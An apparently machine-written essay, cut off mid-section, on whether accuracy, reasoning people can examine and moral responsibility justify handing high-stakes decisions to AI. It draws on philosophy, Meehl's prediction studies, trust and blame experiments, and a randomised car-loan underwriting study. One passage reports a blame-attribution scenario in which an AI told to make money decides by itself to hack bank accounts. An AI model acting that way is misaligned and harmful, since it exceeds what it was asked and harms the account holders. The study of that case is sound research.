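# Accuracy, trustworthy reasoning and moral responsibility as separate grounds for delegating high-stakes decisions to AI

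## Why institutions gave high-risk decisions to human experts

A decision is high-stakes if getting it wrong can take away someone's liberty, life or livelihood. Examples include a bank refusing a loan that a business needs to survive, a court sending a defendant to prison, and an army picking a target. Institutions delegate such decisions by letting a person or system make them, in whole or in part, on their behalf. For a long time they nearly always delegated them to human experts. Since the 1920s they have also been able to use statistical formulas, and they can now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

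Institutions had three reasons to give high-risk decisions to human experts. Experts were the most accurate deciders available. Other people could question their reasoning and, if it held up, trust it. And people could fairly blame an expert who decided badly. A competent expert met all three conditions, so there was little need to ask which reason mattered most. AI systems make the question practical, because a system can do well on one ground and badly on another.

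### Decision support and full automation

An institution can use a machine for decision support, where the system recommends and a human decides, or for full automation, where the system's output takes effect without a human decision on the individual case. A single tool can do both. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to score phoned-in allegations of mistreatment. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) write in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that an investigation is mandatory above a set score, and that otherwise a human screener decides, with the score as one more piece of information. The tool therefore fully automates the decision for families above the threshold, at least for this step, and provides decision support for the rest.

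Human control also comes in degrees. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), an early survey of which tasks people would delegate to AI, distinguished "machine-in-the-loop" arrangements, where a person stays in control and the machine assists, from "human-in-the-loop" ones, which delegate more to the machine. For nearly all the medical tasks, respondents' answers were closest to having the machine only assist, and jury duty was among the tasks they least wanted to delegate. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Buijsman (2026) observes in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that the most visible way to meet such a requirement is to limit the machine to decision support.

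### What each ground rested on

Banks let loan officers decide on loans because the officers were good at predicting who would repay. Accuracy here means how often a decision-maker's predictions or decisions are right, measured against an outcome chosen in advance, such as repayment within the term. To secure it, banks had new officers learn under older ones and start with small loans, and let them keep their authority if few of their borrowers defaulted.

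A judge's decisions are harder to check because often no later event shows whether a sentence was right. Courts therefore depend on the quality of the judge's reasoning. Reasoning is trustworthy when others can examine and question it, and can rely on it because it rests on relevant considerations. A judge hears both sides and writes down reasons, knowing that a higher court may read them. The higher court reviews whether the judge applied the right rules to the right facts, and seldom considers whether the judge predicted the future correctly.

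A commander who orders a strike may have minutes to decide, and the people under fire get no hearing or appeal. The army can, however, name the person who gave the order. A person is morally responsible for a decision when others can fairly ask them to answer for it and blame them for it. Armies assign this responsibility by rank and enforce it through military courts, while civilian professions use licensing and liability. Ross (2022) points out in *AI and the expert* that lawyers face disbarment and doctors can lose their licence. Kim (2024) adds in *Can AI become an Expert?* that the professional community has a duty to sanction its wrongdoers, and can itself be blamed when the misconduct is widespread.

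In practice, more than one ground applies to each of these people. The loan officer can lose her job, and the judge had to qualify for the position. But it is easy to describe decision-makers to whom only one ground applies.

An opaque model, one whose route from input to output is too complex or secret for people to follow, may predict default better than any loan officer, but it gives no reasons to examine. The model itself cannot be blamed for an error, and its builders may have had no way to foresee it. A printed scorecard that awards points for income, savings and past repayment uses only relevant facts, and anyone can inspect it, but it may predict worse than the officer and cannot be blamed either. An official who approves loans by tossing a coin, knowing that she should not, is fully to blame for the results, even though she is not accurate and can give no reason for her decisions.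 Dorsch and Deroy illustrate character without competence with the example of asking a partner who has never cut hair to cut yours. You have good grounds to expect care but no evidence of skill.

Blame can also fall on someone who does not deserve it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and AI, warns that operators may become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they had little power to control. A commander who approves whatever targets a system proposes, with no time to examine them, is liable but probably not morally responsible, because moral responsibility requires that the blame be fair.

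### What 300 fewer errors justify

Suppose a bank has to decide 10,000 loan applications. Its officers get 8% of them wrong, or 800, while a machine gets 5% wrong, or 500. Switching to the machine would help the bank avoid 300 errors.

That is a strong reason to switch. If the errors are of the same kind and do the same harm, anyone who wants to keep the officers should be able to say what justifies accepting 300 avoidable errors. Buijsman connects this reasoning with the philosopher John Rawls's notion of imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough, and a single decision is justified if it comes from applying that procedure consistently. The ethicist Alex John London, whom Buijsman discusses, similarly argues that a doctor who prefers an explainable system to a more accurate one leaves some patients undiagnosed.

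But 300 is a net figure. The machine's 500 errors may affect people whom the officers would have judged correctly. If the two sets of errors are statistically independent, only 40 applicants (5% of 8% of 10,000) get a wrong decision either way. The switch then spares 760 people a wrong decision and harms 460 whom an officer would have judged correctly. The number harmed could range from zero, if all the machine's errors fall within the officers' 800, to 500, if none do.

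The total also doesn't show how many errors are of each kind. Suppose the officers' 800 errors consist of 400 refusals of sound borrowers and 400 loans to people who default, while the machine's 500 consist of 450 refusals of sound borrowers and 50 bad loans. The bank is far better off with the machine, but 50 more sound borrowers go without a loan. Such a design is plausible. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, notes that a bank may build a credit system to keep out risky borrowers even if it also excludes some safe ones.

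One of the 460 has lost her shop because the bank wrongly refused her, when an officer would have said yes. She can ask what the refusal was based on, which some legal systems give people a right to ask, and who is responsible for it. Citing the lower error rate answers neither question, although it may be a good reply to the bank's shareholders or the regulator. Her loss seems to call for blame. If nobody can fairly take that blame, her case falls into what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap in 2004. Critics of autonomous weapons have built one of their main arguments on such gaps.

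The bank might hope to answer her by keeping the officers and showing them the machine's recommendation, but it could not then assume a 5% error rate. Buijsman collects experiments in which people used accurate advice badly. In an artificial task, Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Participants were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem, too much reliance on the advice, among 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A more accurate machine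 can therefore lead to worse joint decisions, and the officer whom the bank keeps for the sake of responsibility may no longer be deciding much.

### How the grounds support one another

An institution that drops one ground may weaken another, since reasons are evidence of accuracy and liability is a motive for it.

The machine's 5% comes from past applications. Dorsch and Deroy take their idea of reliability from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a reliable process must succeed in actual situations and would also succeed in relevant situations that have not occurred. A track record covers only the actual situations. Reasons become useful evidence when a recession starts or the bank begins lending to a new kind of business. If an officer refused a loan because the applicant's only customer was about to close, a supervisor can ask whether that reason still matters under the new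 conditions. With an opaque model, the supervisor mostly has to wait for the errors. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla driving software that mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. People generally find this kind of mistake only through extensive testing.

The child welfare tool shows the same benefit on a smaller scale. Its score tends to rise with the number of allegations, and parents in a custody battle sometimes report each other repeatedly. A screener who knows both facts can discount the score. This works only if the explanation of the score is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced it. An explanation that merely sounds plausible is no guide to new conditions. Human experts also give plausible explanations, and London argues that doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they worked. How much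 reasons count as evidence therefore varies from field to field.

Liability motivates experts to be careful. A doctor who can lose her licence has a reason to look at the scan again. But responsibility does not always make experts more accurate. Kim borrows an example from the philosopher Hugh Desmond about weather forecasters who may have to warn of a deadly hurricane. Some favour stressing the worst case so that people prepare, while others reply that too many false alarms make forecasters less credible and the public less responsive to later warnings. Responsibility makes these forecasters think hard about what a mistake would do to other people, but it can also push them towards warnings that more often turn out to be wrong.

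### Meehl's challenge to the expert's accuracy

Evidence against the belief that trained people predict best appeared long before machine learning. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 paroled offenders. Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each case, such as the type of crime, the offender's age and the number of earlier offences, were favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than the count but predicted failure much worse, and left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided.

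In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered studies comparing clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his conclusion. Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they were selected, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because of a statistical fault. The humans often had better information than the formula. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation using only aptitude score and school grades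 was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

Later work covered more studies and reached similar results. By 1996 Grove had found 136 studies. The formula was more accurate in 64 of them, the clinician was more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64, counting only differences roughly as large as 60% correct against 50%. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference to the comparison, and their years of professional schooling made no important difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the full report by Grove and four colleagues, finds that clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16% of studies, and that they did worse relative to formulas when the data included clinical interviews.

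These results weaken the accuracy ground where institutions thought it was safest, because they had treated training and experience as evidence of accuracy. Grove and Meehl also rejected the claim that professionals "use both" methods. Someone deciding about a particular offender still has to combine the facts by one method or the other, and people using decision-support tools today face the same problem.

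When a formula and an expert are about equally accurate, Grove and Meehl would favor the formula because it generally costs less. That is right if accuracy is all an expert supplies, but an institution that also wants someone to answer for the decision could reasonably choose the human. With the early formulas, institutions did not have to choose between accuracy and reasons, because anyone could redo Burgess's count with a pencil and argue about which facts belonged in it. Later models were more complex and opaque, but even for these models, Buijsman cites several empirical studies that did not find a clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

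### Kim's account of expertise and Ross's objection

Kim, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, starts from the expert's social role instead of error rates. Kim defines an expert as someone who has substantial knowledge of a field and can pass it on and develop it. Laypeople largely lack access to that knowledge and trust the expert's judgement without understanding the rationale. The expert also belongs to a community of experts, which makes the knowledge authoritative. Kim derives three normative components of expertise from this definition: trust, explainability and responsibility. Accuracy appears only as reliability, which Kim considers insufficient.

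An example from Kirkpatrick, Hahn and Haufler shows the difference between relying on someone and trusting them. You are lost on the way to a bookshop and overhear a man giving its address to a taxi driver, so you follow the taxi. You are relying on the driver to do her job. If you instead tell her through the window that you will follow, and she agrees, you are trusting her, because she knows that you depend on her and has shown goodwill. Kim thinks that requiring goodwill is too demanding for experts, some of whom work only for the money. In Kim's view, people want an expert to have sound judgement in situations that nobody foresaw, and they can trust that judgement because they roughly understand how another human mind works. A human driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down in case a child follows. A self-driving car may register only an obstacle and swerve round it at full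 speed, which its passengers could not have predicted.

Kim holds that experts ought to explain their knowledge to laypeople at a suitable level. Many explain badly, but since "ought" implies "can", the duty presupposes an ability that opaque AI lacks. This part of the argument is already dated, because language models now write explanations at whatever level the reader asks for. The difficulty now is whether those explanations accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

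For Kim, responsibility includes taking blame afterwards, but also the obligations and virtues, such as intellectual honesty, that shape the advice while the expert is forming it. Kim considers the Go program AlphaGo as a counterexample, since it plays better than any human and professionals study its moves. Kim replies that AlphaGo has a skill but offers only a probability of winning for each move, without explaining why the move is good. That is enough for a board game, where the stakes are low. A court must presume innocence, so it needs an explanation that fits the particular defendant, which a high probability drawn from other people's cases does not provide.

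Ross, a philosopher at the University of Florida, thinks that critics of opaque AI ask for something people do not get from human experts either, since a patient cannot follow a specialist's reasoning without years of medical training. She draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that laypeople may have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if they have not done the inquiry, are not competent to do it and cannot assess the evidence. Ross thinks patients' trust is justified because institutions certify doctors and strike off bad ones, and because many independent experts tend to reach the same opinion. Standards bodies could certify AI systems in a similar way, and several opaque models with different designs and training data could be checked against one another.

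Kim replies that other doctors can follow an expert's reasoning even when the patient can't. Colleagues can review it, as scientists review research papers, and the patient relies partly on that review. With an opaque model, even specialists in the same field have little to go on except indicators such as accuracy. Kim seems right about reasons, but much of Ross's case still stands, because an institution learns something useful by certifying a model on its accuracy. Certification cannot, however, replace the other function of a licence, which is to hold the doctor responsible. A doctor knows she will lose her living if she is struck off, whereas withdrawing a model from use protects later patients without placing blame on anyone.

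Ross's conclusions are also narrower than her comparison suggests. She would allow an opaque model in an ethically significant setting only if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, no transparent model could practically do it, and nobody could satisfactorily explain the opaque one in the time available. She thinks institutions should prefer a transparent process that performs equally well, and that humans should stay involved to make value judgements and watch for bias. She says these conditions rule out many of the notorious uses already in place.

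### Whether reliability is enough

Dorsch and Deroy, philosophers in Munich, go further than Ross and argue that nobody should want morally trustworthy AI. They note that most philosophers analyse trustworthiness as reliability plus something else, but disagree about what else it requires. For Dorsch and Deroy, to trust someone is to expect that person to do the right thing for the right reasons. Machines cannot meet that expectation because they neither feel nor understand moral norms. Even if they did, it would not help the child welfare screener, who needs to know which scores are wrong, because an adviser of perfect character can still misjudge the danger to a child. If the tool attributed a score of 15 out of 20 to fear rather than sadness, she would have to interpret that as well.

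Dorsch and Deroy argue that the screener needs a second number that shows how reliable the score is. One of their candidates, the F1-score, combines precision *P*, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of actual positives that the model finds, in the formula *F1* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). With *P* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.6, it is about 0.69. But the F1-score describes the model over a whole test set, so it is the same for every call and cannot help the screener pick out the bad scores. The probability that some models attach to each case, which Dorsch and Deroy also mention, suits their purpose better.

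Their thesis has two limits that its slogan leaves out. They still want explanations, including counterfactual ones, such as how far the reliability score would fall if a parent's recent drug charge were not on file. They also restrict the claim to decision support in which a known ground truth allows people to measure reliability. So reliability may be enough for an adviser, because a screener weighs the advice and can answer for the result, but no screener does this for a family above the mandatory threshold. The ground truth also needs care, because the tool predicts the family's long-term involvement with child welfare services, which is not the same as whether a child is in danger.

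*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may abstain. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, which does not require goodwill, reasons or anyone to blame. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The proof constructs a program that runs the system on the program's own code to determine whether the program always finishes. If the system answers yes, the program loops forever; otherwise it stops. An accurate system therefore cannot answer yes, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes the system is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself can never give the answer. A version of the result holds for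 systems that only have to state probabilities correct to within 0.25. The proof relies on worst cases built to refer back to the system, which no loan file will contain, so the theorem does not weaken the case for an accurate credit model.

Susienka would object to delegating these decisions even to a machine that made no errors. She argues that when a court imposes a life sentence or an insurer denies a life-saving treatment, the person deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for a human life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Her objection differs from the responsibility gap philosophers usually discuss, which concerns bad outcomes, because it also applies to correct decisions. The problem arises in relationships that carry duties of care, such as a judge's to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. In her view, the people who hand over such decisions also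 lose something, because they stop exercising their capacity to take responsibility for their own society.

This kind of respect is hard to weigh against errors. At the rates in the bank example, a right to a human decision leads to 300 more mistakes in every 10,000 cases, and the people affected might have preferred a correct decision to the respect. Susienka claims the right only for some high-stakes decisions and would let public deliberation settle which. A life sentence is a strong candidate, much more so than the refusal of a business loan.

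## Experiments on how people judge human and AI deciders

Susienka would let the public settle which high-stakes decisions must stay with humans. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied what the public thinks, mostly by describing a case to online volunteers and asking them to rate the human or machine that decided it. Volunteers usually rate the same decider differently on accuracy, good character and responsibility, which suggests that they don't see the three as one quality. But the ratings overlap more than the philosophers' definitions do.

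These experiments show how people assign trust and blame, but they cannot show whether that trust or blame is justified, since a person can trust an adviser who is usually wrong or blame a program that cannot deserve it. Checking whether trust is justified requires data on outcomes, such as records of what defendants did after release on bail, and checking blame requires an argument about when blame is fair.

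### Capability and moral trust

Malle and Ullman found that the words ordinary people use about trust fall into two groups. Performance trust covers being reliable and capable, and moral trust covers being sincere and ethical. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) applies the distinction to an opaque system that picks targets for weapons. Even if the system finds targets reliably, that may reveal nothing about its moral characteristics, because law and morality sometimes require an army to hold fire when civilians are present.

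Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, measured both kinds of trust with Malle and Ullman's questionnaire. Their 428 online participants, aged 26 on average, played drone operators in a simulation. Some chose where to shoot down a terrorist drone carrying a bomb towards a football stadium. Others chose where to land a drone carrying gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Each problem offered three locations, and the researchers picked problems that had divided people in a pretest. In one, the operator could take an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 or a 48% chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to save anyone, but it saves an average of 28 people, compared with about 44 for each of the others.

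Each participant worked through four problems with a human expert and four with an AI, in random order, with 30 seconds per problem. For some participants, the expert was an adviser who recommended a location, while for the rest it was a decider who had already chosen one, which the participant could veto. The human and AI experts gave advice of the same quality and never a clearly bad option, so differences in the ratings should come from the label "human" or "AI", not performance.

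Participants rated the AI higher than the human for capability (5.66 versus 5.15) but lower for moral trust (4.46 versus 5.00). Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the ratings, was 0.52 for capability, conventionally a medium effect, and 0.30 for moral trust, a small one. Overall, participants trusted the AI slightly more (*d* = 0.24).

The moral gap is probably larger than the measured 0.30. Participants could mark any item as "does not fit", and on average about 121 did so for each moral item when rating the AI, compared with about 45 when rating the human. The scores exclude those answers, so someone who chose "does not fit" because they thought a machine cannot be sincere at all did not lower the AI's sincerity score.

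Participants trusted the expert almost equally whether it advised them or made the decision. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the two arrangements were similar, since participants could always override the expert and were told that they were ultimately responsible. The experiment therefore compared two forms of human oversight and did not test how people would react to full automation.

By 2026 researchers were also studying human experts who use AI. Dennis Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of an ultrasound scan for a blood clot and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two errors or none. Depending on the version, he checked his work in a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or worked while an AI monitored him automatically. He corrected every error, every scan succeeded, and the AI was never wrong. The team pooled the results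 with data from 157 people in an earlier experiment on academic advising. The advising questions, listed in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), ask separately about expertise (how competent or experienced the adviser seemed), integrity (how honest or fair) and benevolence.

Across the two settings, experts who made errors scored 5.05 out of 7 for expertise, against 5.81 for those who made none. They also scored lower for integrity (5.68 against 6.10) and benevolence (5.58 against 5.91). The errors were technical and did no lasting harm, yet they also lowered moral trust in the expert. People evidently distinguish moral trust from trust in expertise, but don't judge the two independently. Trust in the AI hardly changed with the expert's performance.

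Automatic monitoring had a narrower effect. In the medical study, it raised the technician's expertise score to 5.71, from 4.61 with the reference book, but had no significant effect on integrity or benevolence. When the technician asked the AI himself, his expertise score was 4.99, not reliably different from the score with the book. Participants credited the monitored technician with more skill although he performed the same way in all three versions and was perhaps just better supervised. Kim and colleagues discuss a participant's suggestion that the technician receive the AI's alerts on his screen and present the check as routine. A hospital that did this might make its staff seem more expert without improving their skills.

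### Following the advice

The drone operators had less moral trust in the AI than in the human but followed it at least as often. The first two problems showed no significant difference. In the third, 39% of participants switched away from the AI's choice and 46% from the human's, and in the fourth, 38% and 43% did. This evidence is weaker than the trust ratings, because Tolmeijer and colleagues report a six-point gap in the opposite direction in the second problem as no difference, and the five-point gap in the fourth as highly significant. They suggest that reliance grew because neither expert had made a serious mistake. Other experiments have found that people lose trust in a machine faster than in a human once it errs.

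Larger reviews suggest these preferences depend on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21), which varied with the context and was changing quickly. Jackson Lu and seven co-authors reviewed more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personalised treatment.

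The drone problems plausibly meet both conditions, because participants rated the AI as more capable and the people on the ground appeared only as numbers. A defendant or a loan applicant has more reason to want individual attention. People might therefore accept an AI's choice of landing site and still think an AI judge unfair.

### Responsibility and blame

After each set of problems, Tolmeijer and colleagues asked participants how morally responsible they held each party for the collateral damage, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The mean rating was 4.39 for the human expert and 2.64 for the AI, a large difference (*d* = 1.0) and about twice the gap in capability. The AI's programmer averaged 3.69 and its seller 3.81. Participants held themselves equally responsible whether they worked with the human or the AI.

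The researchers conclude that part of the responsibility shifts to the people who make and sell the AI. That goes a little beyond the data, because they did not ask about the human expert's trainers or employers, who might have been rated just as responsible. The ratings also do not show that a responsibility gap has been closed. If the programmer could not have foreseen the harm, a score of 3.69 may only mean that participants were willing to blame someone who did not deserve it.

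"Morally responsible" can also mean several things. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) distinguished eight of these meanings in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, which reports two experiments on bail decisions with about 200 American participants each. The researchers used 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a risk score called COMPAS, and converted scores of 1 to 5 into "grant bail" and 6 to 10 into "deny bail". Each participant read eight cases, half with a human and half with an AI, and learned whether the defendant reoffended within two years. In one experiment the human or AI advised a judge, who always followed the advice, and in the other the human or AI made the decision.

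Participants used a scale from −3 to 3 to rate their agreement with statements about the adviser or decider. The table gives the estimated difference between the human's rating and the AI's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Kind of responsibility | What the statement said | Advisers: human minus AI | Deciders: human minus AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Authority | Has the authority to protect rights or prevent offences | 0.75* | 0.89* |
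| Power | Has the skills needed to do so | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Task | Has the task of doing so | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Obligation | Should ensure that it happens | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Cause | Led to the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Blame | Deserves blame for a bad outcome | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Praise (rated in place of blame after a good outcome) | Deserves praise for a good outcome | 0.13 | 0.46* |
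| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Participants thought humans had more authority, skill and duty to do the job than AI, but blamed the two about equally when it went wrong. Blame differed by roughly a full point between decisions to grant and deny bail, far more than between human and AI deciders. Participants rated answerability highest of all, and they expected an AI decider to justify itself as much as a human judge.

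Lima and colleagues explain the equal blame with a theory by Malle and colleagues, in which people first ask whether someone caused a harm. Participants saw the human and the AI as causing the harm to a similar degree, so they blamed them similarly. But in the same theory, blame for unintended harm also depends on whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Participants attributed less duty and less ability to the AI, so under this theory they should have blamed it less.

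The drone and bail results also seem to conflict, since participants assigned the AI much less moral responsibility in the drone study but equal blame in the bail study. This may be partly because the drone operators could also assign responsibility to a programmer and a seller, whereas the bail participants could only rate the adviser or decider. Blame and liability were also the lowest ratings in the bail study for both humans and AI, which left less room for a difference. Participants may have thought the court or the government should pay, and a program has no assets to compensate anyone with.

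Newer findings are also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews one experiment in which people put less blame on the automated member of a driving team when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. It also distinguishes blame from payment, citing an experiment in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by a machine but expected developers to pay more.

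People may assign blame based more on what each party did than on whether it is a human or an AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a case in which one party tells another to make money, and the second decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants assigned more blame to the hacker, whether the hacker was the human or the AI.

Working with an AI can also increase the blame a person receives. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another human. The drone operators' ratings of themselves showed no such increase, but they were judging their own conduct and had been told they were responsible. If the 2026 result holds up in real institutions, a commander or loan officer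 who approves an AI's recommendations may become a "moral crumple zone", unfairly facing more blame than one who relies on a colleague, even with less control over the outcome.

### Preferences when accuracy is equal

The bail participants wanted AI systems to justify their decisions. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many people want AI to reason as they would with enough time and information, and to report this reasoning truthfully. They surveyed 150 Americans about three imaginary systems. A "process-hidden" AI could not accurately say how it reached its output. The other two could. A "machine-reasoning" AI used reasoning that might feel foreign, and a "human-reasoning" AI used reasoning that its designers had modelled on how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem.

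When told to assume that all three AIs were equally accurate, 86.6% of respondents could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI. They needed to imagine only one such situation, so their choices for particular tasks are more informative. A statistically significant majority chose human reasoning in 5 of 16 tasks, including advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical resources, bail eligibility and military targeting. The survey also covered loan decisions, but Keswani and colleagues do not name them among the five. Respondents leaned towards machine reasoning for investment risk, software faults and credit card fraud, and towards the process-hidden AI for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather.

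Survey respondents also gave their own examples of low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Films and restaurants were common low-stakes examples, and medical treatment was a common high-stakes one. Respondents then rated from 0 to 5 how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI in each situation. All the ratings were higher for high stakes. The increase was 0.80 for a clear explanation, 0.76 for correcting the user's errors and biases, 0.65 for accuracy, 0.55 for being adjustable and only 0.37 for deciding in a similar way to the respondent.

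So higher stakes increased the demand for explanations about twice as much as the demand for similar reasoning. The written answers are consistent with this. Many respondents who preferred the human-reasoning AI said they wanted to know how it had reached its conclusion, but the machine-reasoning AI would also have explained that. One wanted "judgment I can understand, question, and explain to someone else", which is close to what a court expects from a judge's written reasons. Still, some people seem to want similar reasoning for its own sake. For kidney allocation and for unavoidable crashes by self-driving cars, respondents typically ranked a human-reasoning AI they could understand but not modify above a machine-reasoning AI they could both understand and modify.

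In those rankings, however, accuracy meant how well the AI's decisions matched the respondent's own, not how well it predicted who would repay a loan or miss a court date. Holding accuracy equal also removes the hardest choice, which is how much accuracy to give up for other qualities. Most respondents called accuracy essential for both the car and the kidney system, but nobody asked them to make that choice. A bank therefore cannot tell from their answers how many of the 300 avoidable errors its customers would accept in return for reasons they could follow.

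## A randomised comparison of human and automated loan underwriting

From 2013, a large American car-loan company randomly assigned each application to either an automated system or a human underwriter, an employee who accepts or refuses loans and sets their terms. The comparison mainly tests accuracy as a ground for delegation. The automated system did better, partly because of how the company instructed and paid its staff. Studies of other lenders have found conditions in which people improve on automated systems.

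### From an application to a decision

Lenders build a credit model from past loans. For each loan, the lender has facts from the time of application, such as income, debts and repayment history, and a record of whether the borrower defaulted. A fitting procedure finds the combination of facts that best separates defaulters from other borrowers. The lender applies that combination to a new applicant's facts to get a risk score.

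*CredWise* (2026) followed a typical procedure. It trained XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, on loans from 2007 to 2016, used loans from 2017 to decide when to stop training, and kept those from 2018 for the test. It also adjusted the training because defaults are much rarer than repayments. This adjustment tends to push raw scores too high, so *CredWise* calibrated them by fitting an S-shaped curve that turns each score into a probability in line with how often such borrowers defaulted. It counted anyone with a probability of 0.23 or more as a predicted defaulter.

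Where the cutoff should lie depends on what the lender stands to gain and lose. If *p* is the probability of default, the lender expects to profit from a loan when

(1 − *p*) × gain > *p* × loss, or equivalently *p* < gain / (gain + loss).

If a lender gains $1,500 from a borrower who repays and loses $9,000 on one who defaults, it breaks even at a default risk of 1,500 / 10,500, or about 14.3%, which is the cutoff for approval. An applicant with a 10% risk earns the lender 0.9 × $1,500 − 0.1 × $9,000 = $450 on average, while one with a 20% risk costs it $600. A cutoff of 23% would suit a lender that loses about 3.3 times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment.

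The rule requires correct probabilities, not just a correct ranking. Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays (0.5 is no better than guessing). If a faulty model halved every probability, the AUC would stay the same. But an applicant with a 20% risk of default would appear to have a 10% risk, and the lender would approve a loan on which it should expect to lose $600.

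The rule also maximises profit, which can mean making more wrong decisions. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 15% risk of default. Approving them all would be right 85 times, compared with 15 for refusing them all. The lender still refuses them, because the 85 good loans would earn $127,500 at $1,500 each, while the 15 defaults would lose $135,000 at $9,000 each. If the lender could raise the interest rate until each good loan earned $2,000, without causing more defaults, the cutoff would rise to 18.2% and all 100 would get a loan.

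### The car-loan experiment

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analysed the company's records in *Rise of the Machines*. The company lends through dealers, and most of its customers have poor credit. The average interest rate was nearly 19%, and about 23% of the loans defaulted. They describe a process in which a dealer sends a buyer's application to several lenders and picks among their bids, so the underwriter has to offer terms that can beat three to ten rivals.

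About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships went to a human or the machine, with a 50% chance of each. They led to about 140,000 loans, split roughly evenly between the two. The machine was fully automated but much simpler than the term AI suggests. According to Jansen and colleagues, it put the risk factors into a regression equation. The humans followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers and set an interest rate for each tier. The comparison was similar in form to those Meehl collected in 1954.

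The researchers measured profit as the present value of everything the lender got back, minus what it had paid out, as a share of the outlay. Human-underwritten loans earned 26.4%. Machine-underwritten loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower, a 6.8% reduction. Most loans had not reached the end of their term when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate some of the remaining payments. These estimates probably don't explain the result, because among some 18,900 loans whose full term fell within the data, the machine's profit was 2.5 points higher and its default rate 1.7 points lower.

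The published summary says humans and the machine performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, and that human performance fell off on riskier ones while the machine's stayed fairly stable. The appendix gives the machine's lead in profit, in percentage points, for nine groups of borrowers:

| Debt relative to income | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
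| High | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

The machine's lead was largest for the riskiest borrowers, but the machine was ahead in every group, including the safest. "Similar" therefore understates the difference, at least when borrowers are grouped by credit score and debt.

### Why the underwriters fell behind

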